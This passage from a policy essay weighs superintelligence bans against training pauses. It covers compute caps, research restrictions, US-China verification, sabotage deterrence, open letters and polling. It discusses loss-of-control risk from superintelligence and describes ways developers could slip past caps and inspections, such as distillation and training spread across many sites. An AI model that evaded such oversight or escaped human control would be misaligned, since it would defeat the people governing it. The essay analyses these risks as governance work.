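A treaty could lower the cap each year as training becomes more efficient. If training became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4×10²¹ FLOP in five years. But sixteen H100s can perform 4×10²¹ FLOP in about six days, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but might miss one with 1,000. *The Closing Window* concludes that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous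 model.

The rules for changing the cap are therefore almost as important as the cap itself. The US Senate's S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the models it covers, but Congress would have to approve the change by joint resolution. If that took two years, developers could become nine times as efficient. Miotti's draft provides for a review at least once a year, and Aguirre's would let an international agency lower the cap. MIRI's would let the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both approved it.

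A cap might slow research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to develop and test better methods, and that some methods require training large models. But researchers can see the value of many good ideas in tiny experiments. The transformer's advantage was already clear in runs that a single H100 can finish in about a minute. No practical limit on computing power could prevent experiments of that size.

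Progress is also uneven. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make a cap obsolete before its next review.

There's also no known physical reason why 10²⁴ FLOP would be too little to train a very capable AI. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a human brain performs about this much computation while learning over a lifetime. The estimate is rough, and brains differ from AI chips in many ways, but the comparison suggests that the cap protects people only because developers don't yet know how to train a model as efficiently as a person learns.

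### Computing power that a training cap doesn't count

Hooker pointed out that a limit on training misses the gains a model makes when it uses more computing power to work on each answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing law with a training threshold imposes any duty based on this extra computing power. The paper suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that can work longer on each answer.

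A law could count both the compute used to train a model and the compute it uses to answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the logarithms of the two, with a weight for each. If the weights were equal, using a hundredth of the training compute and a hundred times the compute per answer would leave the score unchanged. But users decide how long a model works on their problems, so a developer couldn't know before training whether the finished model would be legal.

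Aguirre's cap on how fast a system runs avoids this problem, because inspectors can measure the speed while the system is working. His limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. However, a law would have to define "system" carefully, because thousands of copies of a model answering separate customers are quite different from thousands cooperating on one project, even though they may use the same chips.

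MIRI's draft mostly doesn't restrict the use of existing models. MIRI justified this in 2025 by saying that those models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That was reasonable then, but METR's study of Anthropic suggests it's out of date. The draft would forbid some of the AI research that companies now do with their models, but to enforce this, inspectors would have to examine what people ask the models to do, which is far more intrusive than checking whether a site is training a new model. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but a government that scanned them for AI research would need access to a great deal of ordinary programming work.

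Distillation raises a similar problem. Developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which gives it much of the larger model's ability for far less computing power. Keep the Future Human would count the computing power used to train the larger model towards the smaller model's total. This prevents developers from using distillation to avoid the cap, but a student who trained a tiny model on text from a frontier model could then exceed it. Aguirre would stop counting where a person has significantly changed the material. An inspector might struggle to tell when that has happened, since many people edit AI-written text.

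Developers might also learn to train one model across many small sites. MIRI's definition treats chips as one group if they work together on the same task, even in different buildings. The draft also restricts research into ways of training outside monitored sites. Checking whether chips meet the definition is harder than checking a building, because the answer depends on what the chips are doing.

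### Restricting research, and the price

A cap that has to fall every year until it reaches ordinary computers can't enforce a ban for decades. Drafters who want a ban to last that long therefore try to slow the improvement in methods as well. MIRI's draft restricts research in four areas:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would bring it much closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing power it needs;
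- training that is spread across many places or designed to get around the limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips.

The treaty's technical body would label each kind of restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring. States would have to forbid anyone from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

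A government has to watch people to find forbidden research. MIRI suggests that officials interview researchers who used to work in restricted areas, track their jobs and place auditors inside some organisations. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and about a million work for the main chip companies. MIRI would watch the chip companies instead of each employee.

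The US has restricted knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so nobody knows whether the rule is compatible with the right to free speech. A ban on publishing AI methods would probably revive that question.

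Encryption may be a better comparison, because millions of people have ordinary uses for it. The US treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but the program PGP spread around the world. AI methods are also widely used. By MIRI's count, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025. A research ban would have to separate dangerous ideas from the everyday work of a large profession.

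Still, a ban could slow research a lot without stopping it. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and few can do frontier work without colleagues, funding and chips. MIRI suggests that governments begin by restricting publication and funding. Secret groups might continue, but they would lose most of what makes the field move so fast, including the freedom to build on one another's results.

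The same freedom lets outsiders check AI companies' claims. The restrictions would also hurt safety research. Someone who found a training method that made models more honest couldn't use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body had added it to the approved list. If the method also made models more capable, as many improvements do, publishing it might be a crime. The draft allows exceptions for safe activities, but officials would decide on them and would have strong reasons to be cautious.

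Researchers might not know what was legal. The draft's test is whether a method would "significantly increase" a model's abilities, which gives little guidance at the start of a project, when researchers don't yet know how well their idea will work. The technical body would answer questions about what is allowed, but in an emergency its head could change that immediately. MIRI also thinks penalties might need to be severe.

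MIRI accepts that a government could misuse these powers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous to freedom because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, possibly ten people or fewer, might hold more power than anyone in history. This argument is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but much weaker for someone who thinks it is decades away, since the surveillance would begin at once. MIRI also suggests narrow powers, public reporting and control by several countries as safeguards. Those would help, but a state that already persecutes scientists could easily use the treaty as a new excuse for doing so.

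A drafter could reduce the burden by treating most research on methods as controlled and prohibiting only work meant to defeat the inspections or replace monitored chips. The law could also let researchers appeal to a court and protect anyone who relied on the regulator's written advice. A milder rule would allow more improvements, but it could still cause a long delay. For example, if it reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from 3 times to 1.5 times, it would take about 14 years, instead of five, before a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that uses 3×10²⁶ FLOP today.

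## Getting rival states to keep the same limit

If one country banned AI research or capped computing power, some of the research would move to other countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI argues that a halt has to cover every country, because otherwise the less cautious ones will keep working towards superintelligence. MIRI proposes starting with the US and China, which do most frontier AI development and could probably get nearly every other state to join. The two governments don't trust each other, so they need a restriction that each would sign and keep even when it suspected the other of cheating.

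### Why the answer depends on beliefs

Suppose two states each decide whether to build superintelligence. A state scores 10 if it builds it first and stays in control, and −10 if its rival does. If the first builder loses control, both states score −100. If both build, each is equally likely to be first, and if neither builds, both score 0. With these invented scores, a government's best choice changes with how likely it thinks a loss of control is.

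| This state | Its rival | Score if the builder certainly keeps control | Average score if there is a 50% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Abstains | 10 | −45 |
| Abstains | Builds | −10 | −55 |
| Builds | Builds | 0 | −50 |

If both governments are certain that whoever builds the system will keep control of it, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Each side would gain by breaking an agreement, so neither has much reason to believe the other's promise.

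If the chance of losing control is 50%, a state whose rival abstains should abstain too, because building would lower its score from 0 to −45. The agreement is then stable as long as each side believes the other is keeping it. But a state convinced that its rival is building would do slightly better by building too (−50) than by abstaining (−55).

How confident does each side have to be? With these scores, a state should abstain if it thinks the chance that its rival is abstaining is greater than

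(1 − p) ÷ 10p

where p is the chance that the builder loses control.

| Chance of losing control | Confidence needed that the rival is abstaining |
|---|---|
| 5% | Even certainty isn't enough |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% |

If both governments put the risk at 10%, inspections would have to be very good, while at 50% ordinary spying might be enough. Evidence of danger that both governments accept could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections would.

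Both governments have to be worried about superintelligence, though. If one sees it as a prize, it will build it, and the other may build it too, despite fearing a disaster, because it expects its rival to.

The country that is ahead also has less to gain from an agreement. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of being first. If it is sure of keeping control, a race is worth 6 to it on average and an agreement is worth 0, so it would refuse even a perfectly verifiable agreement. It would prefer the agreement only if it put the risk of losing control above about 6%. The country behind would prefer the agreement at any level of risk, so the leader has some reason to distrust its rival's warnings about losing control. MIRI accepts that its agreement would give up the US lead.

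### Signing a ban and keeping a pause

Two governments that distrust each other could sign a superintelligence ban fairly easily, because neither would have to close a data centre or cancel a product. Keeping to it would be much harder, because legal work just below the limit looks the same from outside as an illegal project. A government might discover a violation only when its rival already had superintelligence, when it could be too late to respond.

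Arms control offers a rough comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how big it was only after some of its scientists defected. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 covered missiles, which inspectors can count. Soviet and American inspectors visited each other's bases and confirmed the destruction of 2,692 missiles. (The treaty did eventually fail. In 2014, long after the inspections had ended, the US accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and it withdrew in 2019.)

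A training pause is more like the missile treaty, since large training runs need chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. Cheating also brings a smaller reward. A state that secretly trained one model above the cap would have a somewhat better model than its rival, but one still far from superintelligence if the cap is low. The rival would have time to notice and respond.

A pause would require both countries to give up more, however. Their companies would lose their next products, and foreign inspectors would need access to sites that may also be used for military or commercially secret work. MIRI lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its proposal. The proposal would let the US and China each collect their own evidence, so that neither had to rely on an international body's findings.

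So rival states would more readily accept a ban, but a pause is easier to keep. If both governments feared losing control, they would probably do best to adopt the ban as their common aim and have inspectors check limits on training, as in MIRI's draft. Neither restriction would last long if both governments saw superintelligence as a prize.

### How long a halt by one country would last

MIRI estimates that a halt by the US alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the US and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up.

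The six-month figure measures how far behind China is. It is based on the assumption that Chinese companies would keep up their pace after the American ones stopped, which may be too pessimistic about a halt. A company that is behind can copy methods known to work and train its models on the leader's outputs, but once it catches up, it has to find the next improvement itself. However, Chinese spies could close the gap overnight by stealing an American model.

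A Chinese company that caught up with today's best American model would still not have superintelligence, and MIRI says it's unclear how much longer that would take. All else equal, a permanent halt in the US would delay superintelligence by roughly the length of China's current lag, and a Chinese company would then build it.

A later estimate is close to MIRI's. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The estimate compares released models, so it doesn't show how far ahead the labs' internal models are.

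The gap may have grown since then. Suppose a Chinese developer was six months behind Anthropic in October 2025 and continued at the old pace, while Anthropic went 1.9 times as fast, as METR found. A year later, the Chinese developer would need almost 17 months to reach the level Anthropic had by then. But Chinese companies also use AI in their research and learn from American models, so the real gap is probably much smaller.

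American officials and companies tend to describe the lead as large. Anthropic writes that democracies have a "substantial lead in compute". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in making its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Anthropic and Bessent both support restrictions on chip sales to China. Their claims are about hardware, and a country that is years behind in making chips can be only months behind in models if it buys, rents or smuggles enough chips.

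The same restrictions could make a future pause harder to verify. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply. Chips from a separate Chinese industry would be harder for inspectors to track.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

States could also try to stop one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin by spying on it and covertly sabotaging its training runs, then attack its power supply or cooling with malware, and bomb the data centres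 as a last resort.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this situation, because data centres are easy to attack and no state would let a rival gain that much power without acting. They want governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on how an escalation would proceed and by building data centres far from cities.

The idea is attractive because it could work even if both governments see superintelligence as a prize. In the example above, a state that built alone and kept control scored 10. Suppose its rival would try to sabotage the project, and that a ruined project scored −5. Building would then be worse than abstaining if the sabotage had more than a two-in-three chance of success.

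Critics doubt that states could rely on such odds. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't see each other's progress well enough to know when to act. They could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. A superintelligence ban has the same weakness, but under deterrence a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

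Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make a related argument in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because a missile attack is unmistakable and both sides know that retaliation would be devastating. AI progress is gradual, with no obvious moment to strike, and nobody knows how much damage sabotage would do. It might delay a developer that keeps copies of its model and code in several places by only a few months.

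The threat of attack also gives each side a reason to hide its data centres or move them underground, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. If a project's main strength is a better algorithm, bombing its buildings may do little to stop it.

Sabotage seems more useful as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one. A numerical limit on training would make clear to both sides what is forbidden, and inspections would reduce the risk of attacking the wrong target. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, member states would first use sanctions and similar pressure, and would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if they had to.

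### What the two governments said in autumn 2026

President Trump's public position is close to the assumption, in one column of the payoff table, that the builder always keeps control. On 22 September, he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the US was far ahead of China and would stay there, according to Roll Call. In the same speech, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, as *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) also reported.

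The next day, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The headline of Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described tech executives as urging the UN to act. OpenAI made a modest request that week, asking governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

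Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the main talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", referring to the rules on AI, and that this was "China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi sounded more open to limits, saying that both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development is "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

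Xi's words fit a government that fears losing control, but they also fit one that is behind and wants its rival to slow down. They committed China to very little. The official Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no limit on training or ban on superintelligence. The two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

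Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term for AI. Xinhua's list still uses "AI", so a treaty, like a US law, would have to define "super intelligence".

In November, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries share methods for testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help a future ban, which would need tests that both sides accept. The incident channel is less developed. Neither government has said publicly who will staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).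 The channel also depends on each government being willing to report its own failures to its main rival.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US tightened its restrictions on AI chips. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured some minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation. Xi again called for the two countries to work together on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

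Bessent announced the most specific result the following day, when he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise has the same strengths and weaknesses as a superintelligence ban. Both leaders gave up almost nothing by making it, but neither can easily check whether a person in the other country's command centre made the decision.

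Trump shifted from no guardrails in September to minimum ones in November, which is a real but small change. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### The objection to stopping first

Rep. Greg Casar acknowledged in September that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reported. Amodei has raised the worry behind this objection several times. When he announced Anthropic's slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". He had written earlier that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, because AI is so valuable and nobody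 could enforce a deal.

The objection is strong against a long pause by the US alone. If the gap is six or seven months, even a pause as short as the one proposed in the 2023 letter would use up most of it. Casar answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. That's a good reason to regulate AI companies, but it doesn't answer the point about China.

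Still, the objection is a reason to seek an agreement, and some people who make it have asked for one. In July 2026, Amodei and more than 1,100 other employees of frontier labs signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics called the statement naive about China. They may be right, but the US government hasn't tested their claim by offering China a verifiable limit on training.

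A conditional law could meet much of the objection. Congress could pass training limits that take effect only when China adopts comparable limits that American agencies can verify, and that lapse if China abandons its own. American companies wouldn't have to stop first, and the US would have a specific offer to bring to the talks. The weak point is judging whether China is complying, because officials would have incomplete evidence and face pressure from companies that wanted the limits to lapse. The law should therefore specify what evidence counts, such as inspectors' access to declared sites.

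Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They could take a useful first step, without accepting either restriction, by exchanging lists of their countries' largest AI data centres. Any later limit on training would depend on knowing where those are.

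## Building support: who signed in 2023 and who signed in 2025

Before the US could offer China a limit on training, Congress would have to pass one, which would take support at home. Supporters of a superintelligence ban think a ban can win more support than a pause because a ban leaves most AI alone. Their best evidence is the 2025 statement, whose signers include evangelical leaders, a retired admiral and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

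The 2025 statement's demand isn't obviously smaller, though. The ban could last for decades, so people who dislike long restrictions could reasonably see a six-month pause as more modest.

### How many people signed

At some point after 24 March 2026, the Future of Life Institute's website showed 31,810 signatures for the 2023 letter and 134,015 for the 2025 statement. The statement had collected more than four times as many signatures in less time.

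Earlier counts are less consistent. The letter had just over 1,100 signatures when it made the news on 29 March 2023, according to *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). Less than two months later, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the total at more than 50,000. But a year after the launch, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) gave it as "more than 30,000", and the total has hardly grown since.

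The higher figure probably included unverified signatures. Early on, pranksters signed the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Future of Life Institute now confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review each name.

The 2025 statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day and almost 65,000 by about the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. If 50,000 people did sign the 2023 letter within two months, the two texts were much closer in early signatures than in their latest totals. The statement's own website has shown a total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. That figure may be older than the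 134,015 total.

The mix of people who signed is more informative than the totals, which would be a poor measure of public support even if they were accurate. Anyone can sign, people who disagree have no way to register it, and the count depends on how hard the organisers promote the text. By October 2025 the institute's newsletter alone had more than 60,000 subscribers, and the following February the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The 134,015 signatures also amount to only about one person in 61,000 worldwide.

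### The two lists by group

| Group | Well-known signatories in 2023 | Well-known signatories in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Barto | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao |
| AI company staff | Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI; a few researchers at Google DeepMind | Mostaque; researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta |
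| Business leaders | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Wozniak, Richard Branson |
| Politics and political media | Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate | On the left, Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; on the right, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck; seven former members of Congress from both parties |
| Clergy | None among the leading names | The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI |
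| Military | None among the leading names | Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Entertainers | None among the leading names | Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, will.i.am |

The statement drew about as much support as the letter from AI scientists and business leaders. It mainly added signatories from outside technology, particularly conservatives. Their support matters for passing a law because members of Congress pay more attention to evangelical leaders and conservative broadcasters than to computer scientists.

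Who signs also depends on who is invited. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the Future of Life Institute wrote personally to hundreds of leading researchers and people in the industry weeks before it published the 2023 letter. A list that began with those invitations would include few clergy, whatever the letter demanded.

### People who signed only one

Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. Hinton signed only the 2025 statement. He worked at Google in March 2023 and told The New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticise the company publicly until he had left, so his absence from the 2023 letter doesn't show that he preferred a ban to a pause.

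Zvi Mowshowitz refused to sign the 2023 letter but signed the 2025 statement, and he explains why in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thought the letter was deeply flawed, and says people have since used it to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they all wanted an immediate pause. The 2025 statement asks only that, under present conditions, nobody build something that might plausibly be superintelligence. Mowshowitz points out that its loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within a few years. If they're right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

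Musk was the most famous signatory in 2023, but Futurism noticed that his name was missing in 2025, along with those of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. By then Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI. He doesn't seem to have given a reason for not signing.

In May 2023 three company heads, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement didn't call for any restrictions. Tegmark says he invited the chief executives of all the US frontier companies to sign the 2025 statement and none did.

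The post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that not signing is inconsistent, because Musk and Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could and Amodei has wished for more time. But a company head risks nothing by wishing for more time, while one who signed would face questions about why the company was still trying to build what its leader wanted to prohibit.

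The ban's narrower target reassures people who want AI tools but have no stake in superintelligence. But for a company whose stated goal is superintelligence, a permanent or open-ended ban is much worse than a six-month delay. The ban lost few signatures from leaders of such companies, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis hadn't signed the pause letter either.

### Why experts signed the 2023 letter

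Signing a letter does not always mean agreeing with it. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories of the 2023 letter what they had meant by signing. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, some through online forms, and interviewed 21 people. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

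Almost none of them expected a six-month pause. Several didn't think a pause was the right step, and most didn't share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

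They signed to get the attention of different groups. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, while others hoped to alert the public. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought companies that slowed down could point to the letter as some justification for their caution. Baeza-Yates signed because the other names made the letter likely to have an impact, which suggests that famous signatories help attract others.

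Most of them worried about job losses. Others talked about misinformation, fraud, emotional dependence on chatbots, weapons or the power of a few companies. None of them trusted the free market with AI, but they disagreed about how strict regulation should be. Vardi and two others raised the possibility of treating advanced AI like nuclear or biological weapons, while Alessandro Perilli, a former software executive, didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

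The sample is small, and three quarters of the people contacted didn't take part. Participants may have had more complicated views than the others, since someone who simply agreed with the letter had less to explain. The study still shows that some prominent signatories rejected the policy they had put their names to, a finding that doesn't require a representative sample.

Nobody seems to have done a similar study of the 2025 signatories, but their public comments suggest that they too signed for different reasons. In the launch release by Hardin, Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies" to sell advertisements. A superintelligence ban wouldn't prevent that, because much weaker AI can already do it. He might well support a bill against such products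 and have little interest in one that dealt only with superintelligence.

### Critics who wanted a different target

The 2023 letter opened by citing research on AI's risks. The first paper it listed, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), argued that language models string together likely words without understanding them, and described harms such as racial and gender bias. The paper's four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a response to the letter on 31 March 2023.

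They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks to identify artificial media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

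Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also thought the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor.

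A ban limited to superintelligence is even further from what these critics want. The 2025 statement leaves out the 2023 letter's calls for watermarks, audits and liability for harm. To win over people like Mitchell, a drafter would have to add rules for existing AI, which would make the bill broader and give other people more to object to.

### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its 2025 statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

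The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results, which also cover opinions about less capable systems. The survey described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI as systems that would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
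|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Either of these | 57% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it under current conditions | 17% | 16% |

Of these polls, this one comes closest to testing the claim, because the same people gave their views on a broad target and a narrow one. Support for restricting the narrow target was only seven points higher, and a majority also wanted to hold back expert-level AI. The share in favour of development hardly changed. Naming superhuman AI seems to have strengthened the doubts of people who already had them, and may have persuaded some who were undecided.

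Even the seven-point difference may be partly due to the wording. Respondents were told that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. They also reached the description of superhuman AI after they had already thought about the dangers of expert-level AI.

The institute's claim that only 5% support the status quo is based on the share who wanted the technology developed "as quickly as possible". About another 11% would have left superhuman AI to normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo. Tegmark said in the launch release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes these people and everyone who was undecided.

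In the same survey, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, exactly the share that wanted to hold back superhuman AI. So this poll gives no sign that a ban is more popular than a pause. However, the two questions had different formats. People could pick only one answer about superhuman AI, but they could support any number of approaches to regulation, even contradictory ones. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach and 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have backed both.

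The pause in that question would also last until developers had proved their AI safe, which is much longer than six months. The best source for opinion on the 2023 letter itself is an April 2023 survey of 2,444 US adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The organisation told respondents that some technology leaders had called for a pause on certain kinds of AI research and that others disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed and most of the rest neutral.

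YouGov had asked about the same pause in three ways and found between 58% and 61% in favour. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Another included a short argument against a pause, and 60% still supported it. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain its lower figure.

The YouGov versions changed the arguments around the pause but not the restriction itself. None of these polls randomly assigned some people to a question about a ban and others to a question about a pause, which a proper test of the claim requires. A pollster could randomly divide a large sample into four groups and ask each about a different restriction. Each restriction would cover either superintelligence or all models stronger than today's, and would last either six months or until scientists agree that the AI is safe. Comparing the groups would show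 whether people care more about the target or the duration.

The most recent large poll is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which surveyed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. The 64% matches the figure in the 2025 poll by coincidence. A person can think AI is developing too quickly and still oppose both a pause and a ban.

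The party breakdown is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a ban. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast (76% against 54%), but similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI. Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that about eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important. A demand to keep AI controllable may therefore appeal to more Republicans than a demand to slow it down. But it's easy to agree that human control is important when nobody has said what people would have to give up for it.

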